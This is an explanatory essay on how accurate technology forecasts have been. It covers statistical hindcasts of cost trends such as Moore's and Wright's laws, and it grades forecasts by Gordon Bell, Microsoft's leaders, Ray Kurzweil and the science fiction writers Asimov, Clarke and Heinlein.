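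Farmer and Lafond used only six years of data for each forecast (m = 5). They forecast every possible later year from every possible starting year, which gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 had lead times of up to 20 years. Because volatility (K) differs between technologies, they divided each error by the volatility estimated at the time of the forecast. This let them pool errors from technologies as different as milk and microchips.

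The errors grew with lead time at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, even after a correction for estimating K from so few years of data. A typical error was therefore about 1.4 times the expected size.

The reason is probably *autocorrelation*, in which one year's shock tends to resemble the next year's. Good and bad years then come in runs, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added this to the model by letting a fraction of each year's shock, θ, carry over into the following year. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones within the range expected from chance at all lead times up to 20 years. The overall spread of the errors also matched.

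This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the errors. Their estimates of θ from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, too low to explain the errors. They suspect that θ differs between technologies and that most of their records are too short to measure it. The agreement is still some evidence, because it was far from certain that a single value of θ would fit 20 different lead times. The underlying rates of improvement also seem to have been fairly stable, since forecasts became more accurate when Farmer and Lafond used up to 16 yearly changes instead of 5.

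Costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted in long-range forecasts. This bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years. There was some evidence of it in longer forecasts, but these covered fewer technologies.

The 8,212 forecasts also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Many cover overlapping years, and long records produce far more forecasts than short ones. The record for American milk runs for 79 years and accounts for 2,701 of the forecasts, about a third. Farmer and Lafond allowed for the overlaps by simulating thousands of artificial data sets with the same structure. They also found that the pattern changed little when they gave every technology equal weight or randomly removed half of them.

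### A ten-year forecast

Suppose a forecaster has m = 20 yearly changes in the cost of transistors and wants to predict the cost τ = 10 years ahead. Without the corrections for small samples and autocorrelation, the standard deviation of the error is K × √(τ + τ²/m) = K × √(10 + 100/20) = K × √15, or about 3.87K.

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Over ten years, the logarithm of the cost should fall by 5.0, and the cost itself by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The error is 0.24 × 3.87 = 0.93 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of about 2.5. The cost therefore has roughly a two-thirds chance of falling by a factor of between 59 and 376.

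Transistor costs fall so fast that this wide range corresponds to only a short time. Dividing the error of 0.93 by the yearly drift of 0.50 gives about 1.9 years, so costs would typically reach the level forecast for year ten about two years early or late.

The table shows the same calculation for other technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and K. DRAM is a computer's main working memory.

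| Technology | Drift | K | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error in cost | Typical error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 330-fold | Factor of 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 148-fold | Factor of 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 90-fold | Factor of 4.4 | 3.3 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400-fold | Factor of 25 | 3.8 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | Factor of 1.8 | 5.8 |
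| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2-fold | Factor of 1.4 | About 15 |

Allowing for autocorrelation with θ = 0.63 widens the transistor error to a factor of about 3.5, or 2.5 years, and the DRAM error to a factor of about 7.2, or 4.4 years.

These forecasts improve on an assumption of no change much more for some technologies than for others. If transistor costs fell as forecast, assuming no change would be wrong by a factor of 148, whereas the trend forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5. For aluminium, the expected fall is smaller than the typical error, so assuming no change would work almost as well as using the trend.

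Technologies that improved faster also had more irregular trends. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, though they suggest that faster progress may involve riskier investments or may magnify fluctuations. The future cost of a fast-improving technology is therefore harder to forecast, but the date when it will reach a given cost is not necessarily harder to forecast. By this formula, a typical ten-year forecast for a very fast-improving technology is wrong by about three years, whatever its exact rate of improvement, and timing errors are larger for slower technologies.

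### What the 53 technologies leave out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines, maize, sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but the decision relied on each technology's whole record. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which costs would keep falling. The error formula might have worked for the 13 too, since it doesn't require costs to fall, but the hindcasts don't test this.

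The selection leaves out technologies such as nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. A forecaster who assumed that every new energy technology would get cheaper would also have underestimated its cost.

The researchers who built the database chose technologies mainly because someone had published data on them. People may be more likely to collect and publish long records for products that succeed, which would make progress look steadier than it is. The 53 technologies are also far from representative of computing. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of them as chemicals, a group that includes metals, and only four as hardware: transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes. Those four account for 1,157 of the 8,212 forecasts, or about 14 percent.

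Other flaws in the data probably made the forecasts look less accurate than they should. Some records contain prices, which can move differently from costs, and some products changed over time. A television set from the end of a record was much better than one from the beginning, so the fall in the cost of a set understates the progress. Farmer and Lafond expect cleaner data to produce more accurate forecasts.

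Nearly all of the records are also of unit costs or prices. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) note in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a study of almost the same data, that the records for milk and cars measure performance instead. None of the records covers clock speed. Several records contain breaks in trend, and the results include the errors from those breaks, but the hindcasts provide little evidence of how often a long performance trend stops.

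### Wright's law

Moore's law relates cost to time, while *Wright's law*, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, relates it to experience, measured by the total number of units ever made. Each time that total doubles, the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage, which is about 23 percent for solar modules.

If experience causes the savings, Wright's law should produce better forecasts than Moore's law, because it can take account of booms and slumps in production. Farmer and Lafond report that Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared several such formulas on almost the same data and found Moore's and Wright's laws roughly tied for first.

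Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with hindcasts of 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew each product's future production. Even so, it did only slightly better than Moore's law, mainly at the longest lead times, where there were few forecasts. The two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

A forecaster can use either experience or the calendar for most of these technologies because their production grew at a fairly steady percentage rate. Experience, meaning total past production, then grows steadily too, and even more smoothly, because adding up many years evens out the good and bad ones. If the logarithm of total production grows by r a year, and the logarithm of cost changes by ω for each unit increase in the logarithm of total production, then the logarithm of cost has a yearly drift of μ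 = ωr. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated ω at −0.380 and r at 0.318, which gives a drift of −0.121, the same as the drift they measured directly.

The close match also means that the data can't show whether more production causes lower costs. More production may make a product cheaper, but a cheaper product also sells more, and research may lower costs independently of both. If Wright's law describes a real cause, a government can bring down the cost of a new technology sooner by subsidising production. If costs fall over time regardless of production, the subsidy mostly buys equipment at a higher price than it would have cost a few years later.

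A drawback of forecasting costs with Wright's law is that someone must first predict production, which depends on how many people adopt the technology. Farmer and Lafond expect production to depart from a steady trend more often than costs do. In 2015 they noted that if solar power kept growing at its past rate, it would supply 20 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In an International Energy Agency scenario that was optimistic about renewables, solar panels would generate 16 percent of electricity, a much smaller amount of energy, in 2050. A forecaster using Wright's law for solar modules would have had to choose between these very different projections of adoption.

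## Gordon Bell, Microsoft and the next kind of computer

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts cover costs, so they can't show whether someone who predicts trends well can also predict what people will use. Gordon Bell (1934–2024), an American engineer, made both kinds of forecast. He ran research and development at Digital Equipment Corporation, which was known for minicomputers, machines that were smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of the time. He later became a researcher at Microsoft. Bell reviewed his forecasts since 1960 and discussed some new ones in *The Folly of Prediction*, a talk he gave at a 1997 computing conference, according to his own list.

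The table combines forecasts from the talk with some from *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997), an essay he wrote with a Microsoft colleague.

| Kind | Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Chip progress will level off after six years | 1972 | It continued |
| Trend | A $1,000,000 computer will cost $8,000 by 1997 | 1975 | About right, in Bell's judgment |
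| Trend | About 40 gigabits of memory per chip by 2010 | 1997 | 4 gigabits |
| Trend | Petaflop computers possible by 2010 | 1997 | First one in 2008 |
| Application | Speech recognition by 1980 | 1960 | About 20 years late, in Bell's judgment |
| Application | A computer with 1,000 processors by 1989 | Not stated | 1996 |
| Application | Videophones in wide use by 2001 | 1996 | Not in wide use |

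The older forecasts come partly from Bell's memory, and his accounts sometimes differ. In the talk he dated his theory of computer classes to 1972, but the essay dates it to 1975. He told the conference he had been sure in 1960 that speech recognition would arrive by 1980. According to the essay, he had expected only that *useful progress* would take 20 years.

Other dates in the talk are also doubtful. Bell cited a rule that a discovery takes 11 years to become a commercial success, and supported it by dating the transistor to 1946 and the integrated circuit to 1956. The essay gives 1947 and 1958, which would shorten his two intervals from 11 years to ten and nine. Bell also chose which forecasts to mention, so readers can't calculate a hit rate from them.

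### What Bell expected in 1972

In a talk at MIT in 1972, Bell predicted that computers would get faster and cheaper, and that a new, lower-priced kind would appear every decade. He expected a whole computer to fit on one chip eventually, and he thought computers badly needed networks because people were carrying information between them by hand. All of this was broadly right, but he gave no dates apart from the ten-year interval.

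His worst trend forecast, from the same talk, was that semiconductors would improve for six more years and then level off. By his reckoning, transistor counts were still doubling every 18 months 25 years later.

Bell blamed the product cycle. A new generation of chips took about three years to develop, and engineers could see only the generation in development and the one after it, so progress seemed to them to end after about six years. Bell concluded that people working on a technology tend to be too cautious about its future, while visionaries with no product to build tend to be too optimistic.

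This explains his own mistake well, but it doesn't hold for engineers in general. The ITRS experts also worked in the chip industry, and their forecasts of clock speeds were far too high. Bell's forecast that chips would level off is also hard to reconcile with his forecast of a cheaper kind of computer every decade. Computers could hardly have kept getting cheaper at that pace if chips had stopped improving in 1978.

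His 1975 price forecast went much better, and he got the price of a given amount of computing about right. He expected the price of an eight-megabyte computer that several people could share to fall from $1,000,000 to $8,000 by 1997, or about 20 percent a year, the same rate that Bell and Gray give for complete computer systems. But he didn't foresee that mass production would push prices down further or that people would buy 100 million personal computers a year.

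Bell and Gray thought this was typical of him, since his hardware forecasts tended to be too cautious and his software forecasts too optimistic. Despite knowing this, they "optimistically" assumed in the same essay that by 2010 every device with electronics in it, including toys and watches, would be able to listen and talk. Apple did not put its voice assistant, Siri, on the iPhone until late 2011, and many toys and household appliances still had no speech recognition then.

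### His numbers for 2010

Bell calculated that memory chips would hold "40 gigabytes" by 2010 if capacity kept doubling every 18 months. He probably meant gigabits, which are one-eighth the size. He started from a 1972 chip that held "1K", which was 1,024 bits according to Bell and Gray's figures. Doubling that every 18 months for 38 years gives about 43 gigabits.

In February 2010, Samsung had just begun mass-producing 4-gigabit chips with twice the density of their predecessors, according to *Samsung Expands Green Line-up with 40nm-class 4Gigabit DDR3* (2010). Bell's forecast was about ten times too high, or eighty times too high if he meant gigabytes. On his schedule, 4-gigabit chips would have arrived in 2005, so the industry was about five years late. Most of the delay came after he made the forecast. Chip capacity doubled every 18 months from 1972 to 1996, but only about every 28 months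 from 1996 to 2010.

A more radical estimate was far less accurate. In January 1997, researchers at the University of Minnesota stored a single electron in a cell seven nanometres across. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, noted that this could put 2.5 petabytes on a chip by 2010, about five million times as much as Samsung's chip held. Unlike Bell, who based his estimate on 25 years of manufactured products, Myhrvold relied on one laboratory result.

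Supercomputers, in contrast, arrived early. The US Department of Energy wanted a machine capable of a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second, by 2010. That was about a thousand times faster than the best machines of 1997. Bell broke the increase down as follows:

- better chips: 100-fold
- more money for each machine: 2-fold
- combining the department's three computing centres: 3-fold
- more competition: perhaps 3-fold

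Together these would have given an 1,800-fold increase, so he thought a petaflop by 2010 was possible in theory. The first petaflop machine, IBM's Roadrunner, reached 1.026 petaflops in June 2008 (TOP500, 2008). Supercomputer builders had an advantage over memory makers because they could add processors and spend more money as well as wait for better chips.

### Bell's law of computer classes

Bell's most influential forecast is between a platform trend and an application prediction. *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (Bell, 2008) defines a computer class, such as mainframes, minicomputers or personal computers, as a set of computers in a particular price range with its own programming environment, network and user interface. *Bell's law* holds that a new, cheaper class forms about once a decade and creates a new industry, and that older classes may die as cheaper ones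 take over their work.

The ten-year interval follows from prices. Bell and Gray assumed that a new class becomes possible when the cost of a useful computer falls by a factor of ten. If the price of a given function falls by 20 percent a year, after ten years it will be about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰) of what it was. The prices in their history roughly fit this pattern. Mainframes cost about $1,000,000 in the 1950s, minicomputers about $100,000 in the 1970s, and personal computers about $2,000 in the 1980s.

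Established manufacturers could offer the cheaper machines themselves, but they usually add performance and leave the price alone. Bell (2007), in *Bell's Law for the birth and death of computer classes*, an earlier draft of the paper, gave a numerical example. Suppose a computer costs 1 unit to buy and another 3 to run, and its performance is 4, so the customer gets 4 ÷ 4 = 1 unit of performance for each unit of cost. The manufacturer has two options for the next model:

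- **Same price, twice the performance:** 8 ÷ 4 = 2
- **Same performance, price cut by a quarter:** 4 ÷ 3.75 = 1.07

Existing customers get much better value from the faster model, and they also want to keep using their old programs and data. That leaves the bottom of the market to new companies. According to the draft, 92 companies formed during the rise of the minicomputer, and only IBM and Hewlett-Packard were still making computers in that class by 2000.

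Smartphones fit most of this pattern. They brought a new interface, new programming environments and a new industry, and they took over much of what people had done on personal computers. In his 2008 paper, Bell predicted that phones, cameras, music players and satellite navigation would merge into one device that would become "the worldwide personal computer, circa 2010". The forecast was good but not very long-range, since the draft is dated 7 July 2007, about a week after the first iPhone went on sale. Bell and Gray's 1997 list of future classes has entries for web-connected phones and televisions and for speech-controlled computers, but none for smartphones.

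The smartphone fits Bell's law less well on price. Bell's paper describes a $188 laptop as costing about half as much as the cheapest PC of 2008, so a basic PC cost less than $400. The first iPhone cost $499 even with a phone contract. It was smaller and more convenient than a PC but not cheaper, and low-priced smartphones came later. Good phones have since followed another part of Bell's law, that an established class of computer improves at a fairly constant price. Asian Scientist's *An Exemplary Engineer* (2017) reported that in the decade after the first iPhone, processor speed quadrupled and storage grew 16-fold, without phones costing very much more.

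*Cloud computing*, in which customers rent processing and storage in large data centres, is harder to classify. Bell foresaw most of the equipment. His 2008 paper describes clusters of up to a million processors and small devices that rely on "large central stores" for people's photos, music and video. But his law classifies computers by purchase price, and cloud customers rent a share of a very expensive machine, so cloud computing is a new class only if rental prices count too. Forecasters who can decide whether they count after the event are more likely to find one new class per decade.

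Bell's law is therefore useful for general predictions. A forecaster in 1997 could have used it to predict that a smaller, cheaper kind of computer would appear within ten or fifteen years, but would still have had to guess which device it would be and what people would do with it.

### From the Picturephone to video calls

Bell's videophone forecast is weak evidence of what he believed. In 1996 he bet his friend Jim Gray that videophones would be in wide use by 2001, but he told the conference that he expected to lose. He made the bet to push himself to work on the technology.

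He had reason to be doubtful, because AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had already tried to sell video calls. It showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and opened public booths in three cities, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. According to the popular history site Flashbak, customers made 71 calls in the first six months and none in the final year.

A version for offices followed on 1 July 1970, when eight companies in Pittsburgh began using the service. It cost $150 to install and $160 a month (about $1,057 in 2020 dollars) with 30 minutes of calls, according to TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020). The system was also expensive to build, because each set needed three pairs of wires to the exchange instead of one, with an amplifier every mile.

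AT&T expected the Picturephone to have 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets, and by July 1974 it had only five. Chicago, the next city to get the service, peaked at 453 sets in early 1973, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*. That was less than half a percent of the national forecast for 1975. BizTech (2017) estimates that AT&T spent half a billion dollars on Picturephone research and development between 1966 and 1973.

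One of several proposed explanations is that people did not want to be seen on the phone. A 2001 AT&T analysis reached this conclusion, according to *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, Mack's lecture notes on the history of technology. This can't be the whole explanation, because millions of people now make video calls every day, though attitudes may have changed since.

Cost and the lack of other users explain more. A Pittsburgh subscriber in 1971 paid $160 a month and could see only the people at 32 other sets in the city. Bell and Gray argued that video telephony has little value until nearly everyone has it, and no company could reach that point by selling an expensive device to one customer at a time.

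Video calls spread once they no longer needed a special device. Mack notes that Skype, which started in 2003 and later added video, ran on computers people already owned. Apple added FaceTime video calling to the iPhone in 2010. In *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*, Alvino Young (2020) quotes a historian who called FaceTime, Skype and Zoom "easily accessible" compared with the Picturephone.

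Bell and Gray came close to predicting this. Their 1997 list includes a single connection for telephone, videophone, television and data by 2010, with "video capable devices of all types". They expected these devices to include video at no extra cost, but thought it would run over ordinary telephone lines. This forecast did better than Bell's bet because it depended on cheap cameras, processors and network connections, not on people buying videophones.

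The forecasters look more accurate if we judge them on the use they predicted rather than the product. AT&T was right that people would make video calls, but decades too early, and Bell was off by about ten years. Both were wrong about the product, because neither the Picturephone nor any other dedicated videophone became common.

### Microsoft, the web and the iPhone

In the mid-1990s Bell also predicted a *network computer*, a cheap machine that would get its programs from central computers. He recalled that friends at Microsoft and Intel had assured him nobody wanted a computer costing less than $2,000. By 1998 manufacturers were trying to build home computers for under $1,000.

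Microsoft's leaders also made forecasts. Myhrvold argued in his 1993 memo *Road Kill on the Information Highway* that cheap computing and digital networks would disrupt one established industry after another. Bill Gates told his executives in his May 1995 memo, *The Internet Tidal Wave*, that the internet was the most important development since the IBM PC. He saw that the web could become a platform on which other companies build software, and he warned that programs written for Netscape's browser, then the leading one, could make the underlying operating system unimportant. He also worried that someone might build a web device far cheaper than a PC.

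Much everyday software now runs in browsers, but Netscape did not benefit for long, because Microsoft's browser took most of its users within a few years. As with video calls, Gates was right about a new use of computers, but the product he had in mind did not last.

Microsoft's leaders were less clear about how people would get online. In the first edition of his book *The Road Ahead*, published six months after the memo, Gates still treated the internet as a forerunner of the "information highway". He revised the book heavily the following year to make the internet central. The cheap web device he had worried about turned out to be a phone, and Microsoft did badly in that market.

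Dan Luu, a programmer who has graded the records of many futurists, credits Microsoft's early leaders with "uncanny accuracy" about which technologies would matter. But he considered their time frames too vague to score, the same problem Muehlhauser found in older forecasts. Luu also picked these forecasters from memory because he already thought they had done well, so we can't infer from their success how often well-informed executives are right.

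The memos had another advantage over ordinary forecasts, because Gates could act on his predictions. Microsoft released its first web browser three months after *The Internet Tidal Wave*, and its work helped make the web as important as he had predicted.

Steve Ballmer, who succeeded Gates as chief executive, made a more precise forecast in April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale. He told *USA Today* that it had no chance of gaining significant market share. He thought $500 was too much for a phone, especially one that mobile networks already subsidised, and suggested Apple might get 2 or 3 percent of all phone sales.

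Ballmer gave no date for this forecast, and his numbers were about right for a while, though people often quote it as one of the worst in computing. According to the research firm Gartner, Apple sold about 3 percent of the world's mobile phones in 2010. By 2015 its share was about 12 percent, and the iPhone had become one of the most profitable products ever sold.

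## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Microsoft's early leaders rarely gave dates, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil made hundreds of dated forecasts. Several people have since graded them, and the results range from 7 to 86 percent correct.

Kurzweil started a company in 1982 to build a typewriter that would take dictation, and he later became a director of engineering at Google. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of technological change because so many technology companies fail through bad timing, even when they build what they intended.

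### From computing power to products

Kurzweil begins with a platform trend, such as the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, and extrapolates it. He then works out what computers of that power could do and when people will use them for it.

Kurzweil also expects the trend to speed up. With ordinary exponential growth, computing per dollar doubles at regular intervals, but he expects the intervals to get shorter because better technology helps people develop the next technology faster. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns". He accepts that any single technology eventually slows down, but he assumes that a new one will always take over.

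In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected hardware progress to accelerate. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second by 2009, and that a $4,000 computer would perform 20 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁶) by 2019, which he took to be the capacity of the human brain. These forecasts imply a 5,000-fold increase in computing speed per dollar in ten years, or a doubling about every ten months. By comparison, transistor costs fall about 148-fold in a decade at the rate Farmer and Lafond estimated.

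The 2009 forecast was technically true, according to Luu, but he does not give Kurzweil credit for it because it leaves "calculation" undefined. The 2019 forecast was far too high. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, compares it with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and could perform about 11 trillion calculations a second. The machine Kurzweil predicted would have cost about $6,000 in 2019 dollars and been about 1,800 times faster. Using a cheaper source of computing power than an iMac and a looser definition of "calculation" would narrow the gap, but probably not by enough to make the forecast correct.

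Kurzweil mostly expected applications too early. He predicted that driverless cars would be in use by 2009, mainly on highways, and that by 2019 the law would forbid people to drive on highways without a computer's help. In 2009 driverless cars were still experimental, and in 2019 people were still driving nearly all cars themselves. He also thought that by 2019 glasses and contact lenses would beam virtual reality onto the retina, and that artificial touch would be so convincing that people would prefer virtual sex to real sex.

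Kurzweil was right about what speech recognition could do by 2009 but wrong about how widely people would use it. As he predicted, people could give their computers spoken commands, though this worked poorly. He also predicted that people would create most text by speech, but they were still typing most of it.

Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by studying the shape of a curve without asking what produced it. Kurzweil's chart of progress in chips included one very old point from before silicon. That point made the fitted curve bend upwards, which he took as evidence that growth was accelerating. Engineers at the time expected the opposite, and Luu recalls that even undergraduate courses covered the coming end of Dennard scaling.

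Kurzweil applied the same reasoning outside computing, with even less support from the data. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year. Luu puts the actual increase at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

### Grades from 7 to 86 percent

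The highest grade, 86 percent, is Kurzweil's own. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him, publicised it in an article that said 115 of the 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the score would be 78 percent.

Luu graded the list of predictions on Wikipedia that Diamandis had cited. He read each one literally, so an event that came late counted as a miss, and a forecast that joined several claims with "and" had to be right about all of them. Of the 59 forecasts he could grade, four passed. Counting three borderline cases as correct raised the score to 7 of 62, or 11 percent.

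Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has studied AI predictions, recruited volunteers to grade the forecasts instead. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he asked nine people to rate 172 predictions about 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. A separate group graded them through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020, Armstrong had 34 volunteers rate 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 percent of the ratings were "true", 12 percent "weakly true", 10 percent undecided, 15 percent "weakly false" and 52 percent "false".

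| Grader | Forecasts | Treatment of "almost right" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | Right if off by a year or two | 86% right |
| Luu | 59, for dates from 1985 to 2019 | Wrong | 7% right |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172, for 2009 | "Weakly true" or "weakly false" | 42% true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172, for 2009 | "Weakly true" or "weakly false" | 30% true or weakly true |
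| Armstrong's volunteers | 105, for 2019 | "Weakly true" or "weakly false" | 24% true or weakly true |

The 86 and 7 percent scores are for different sets of forecasts. Armstrong quoted Kurzweil's score in 2013, so it can't reflect what happened by 2019, but more than half of the forecasts on Luu's list are about that year. Luu also left out the forecasts of raw computing power because he considered them undefined. His 7 percent is therefore mainly a score for products and uses, and is little evidence of how well Kurzweil predicted platform trends.

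How graders divide up a forecast matters too. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "intelligent roads", which communicate with cars, would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers explained in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* that he had marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. The score depends on the rule:

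- **Each claim counts separately:** one of two is right, or 50 percent.
- **Both claims must be right:** none of one is right, or 0 percent.

The correct half of this forecast is also the easy half, since it only says that most roads will stay as they are.

Kurzweil judged his own forecasts more generously than even a lenient rule about near misses would. He had predicted that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In defending this forecast, he counted each core of a multi-core processor as a separate computer.

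But Luu's strictness also has a drawback. The forum post *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022) objects to treating every near miss as false. Suppose that in 1960 one person predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, while another predicted an event for 1965 that still hasn't happened. Both predictions were wrong, but the first would have been much more useful to anyone planning for the future.

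Luu mainly objects that the 2019 grades are percentages of ratings, not of predictions. If 12 percent of all ratings are "true", the volunteers didn't necessarily judge 12 percent of the predictions true, because those ratings may be scattered over many statements that most volunteers thought were false. Luu averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only three of the 105 rounded to "true", while 32 were clearly false.

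The forum post also gives other counts of the same data. Six statements had a median rating of "true", and 14 statements had "true" as their most common rating. Depending on the method, between 3 and 13 percent of the predictions were clearly true. Luu's 7 percent falls inside that range, so his low score is not just the result of unusually harsh grading. Most of the difference between his score and the volunteers' 24 percent comes from whether "weakly true" counts as a success.

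Kurzweil's score fell from 42 percent for 2009 to 24 percent for 2019. The graders and the statements were different, but both sets of forecasts came from the same book and Armstrong used the same scale. This makes the comparison of ten-year and twenty-year forecasts cleaner than most old records allow. The 34 volunteers agreed unanimously on five of the statements about 2019, rating them all false. Those five were about virtual reality or three-dimensional phone calls.

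None of these grades has a baseline for comparison. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance, but nobody who discussed his results could say what score to expect from chance. Hindsight also makes it hard to tell which forecasts were easy. Some readers thought China's rise as a powerful economy was already obvious in 1999, but another pointed out that its growth could have stalled as Japan's had.

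### Luu's comparison with other forecasters

Luu graded Kurzweil as part of a larger project to find out which forecasting methods work. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their results. Few had made enough precise predictions to score. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent on the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent for *Futurewise* (1998). Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt were mostly too vague to grade, although Luu thought some of Naisbitt's general descriptions of the future were quite good.

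One of Dixon's mistakes shows how a forecaster can predict a trend correctly and still be wrong about its effects. He predicted roughly how far the cost of phone lines would fall, and concluded that by 2005 people would have many of them at home. But people had little use for more lines, however cheap, and mobile phones and broadband gave them other ways to connect. Dixon had even expected mobile phones to spread faster than they did.

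Since nobody on Wikipedia's list had a good record, Luu added some people he remembered as accurate. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who had published nine gradable predictions about software in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scored him at 4.5 out of nine, or at seven or eight if being roughly right was enough. Another was the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions, so he wins when nothing dramatic happens. That takes good judgment, but it would not have helped anyone foresee the smartphone. Luu also included the Microsoft memos.

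Luu concluded that detailed knowledge works better for forecasting than a single big idea. Yegge and the Microsoft executives understood the technology they wrote about and examined their own past mistakes. The futurists applied a few favourite ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to every subject and tended to remember only their successes.

Luu admits that choosing the accurate forecasters from memory "introduces quite a few potential biases". He is less worried about Yegge, who kept making accurate predictions after Luu noticed him. But Yegge had an easier task than Kurzweil, because he predicted smaller changes over a shorter period. Luu answers that the futurists' short-range forecasts were also far below 50 percent correct. He also acknowledges that knowledge doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Steve Ballmer dismissed the iPhone despite having information as good as Gates's.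 The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Kurzweil's method works badly, but much weaker evidence that experts forecast well.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thought futurists deserved more credit. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade predictions by science fiction's "Big Three" writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them for that reputation, not because he knew how accurate they had been.

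Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and none of their fiction. It sorted the predictions into three groups: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. The table covers predictions with lead times of at least 30 years. Karnofsky left the ambiguous cases and near misses out of his percentages, and the last column gives the percentages with them counted as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Stricter score |
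|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. On the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein got only one of 17. Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and photographs and read passages from books. AT&T was already showing its Picturephone in 1964, but few people were thinking of reading books on a phone. But Asimov was wrong to expect that cars would travel a foot or two above the ground.

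Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was mediocre but far from hopeless, and he rated Kurzweil's between "mediocre" and "fine". He noticed that people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right and look foolish mainly because they sound so certain. He conceded that there was no clear benchmark for a good score.

Arb also separated predictions that were only about what technology would be able to do from those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Excluding ambiguous cases, the three writers together got 51 percent of the capability predictions right and 35 percent of the others. All three did better on capability. Clarke made most of the predictions, so the totals mostly reflect his record, but the result agrees with Wise's finding that Americans predicted changes in technology better than its effects.

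Luu replied that Karnofsky had "rounded up". He would count near misses as wrong, though he accepts that the three writers would still score well above the futurists he graded himself. His more serious objection is that Arb accepted predictions too vague to be wrong. It marked one passage "unambiguously right" although the writer had only asked questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Another prediction it accepted was that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent with time.

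A later check suggests that Arb's grading was somewhat generous. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. Ten of them matched predictions that Arb had graded, and seven of those received the same grade. The model's grades were generally harsher than Arb's, even after Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring them closer.

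Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what this history implies for forecasts of advanced AI. Karnofsky expects them to do better than the science fiction writers' casual guesses, because today's forecasters gather evidence, weigh arguments and state probabilities. Luu replies that a stated probability is only as good as the forecaster's understanding, and that a complicated model can hide a guess about something as basic as the future price of computing.

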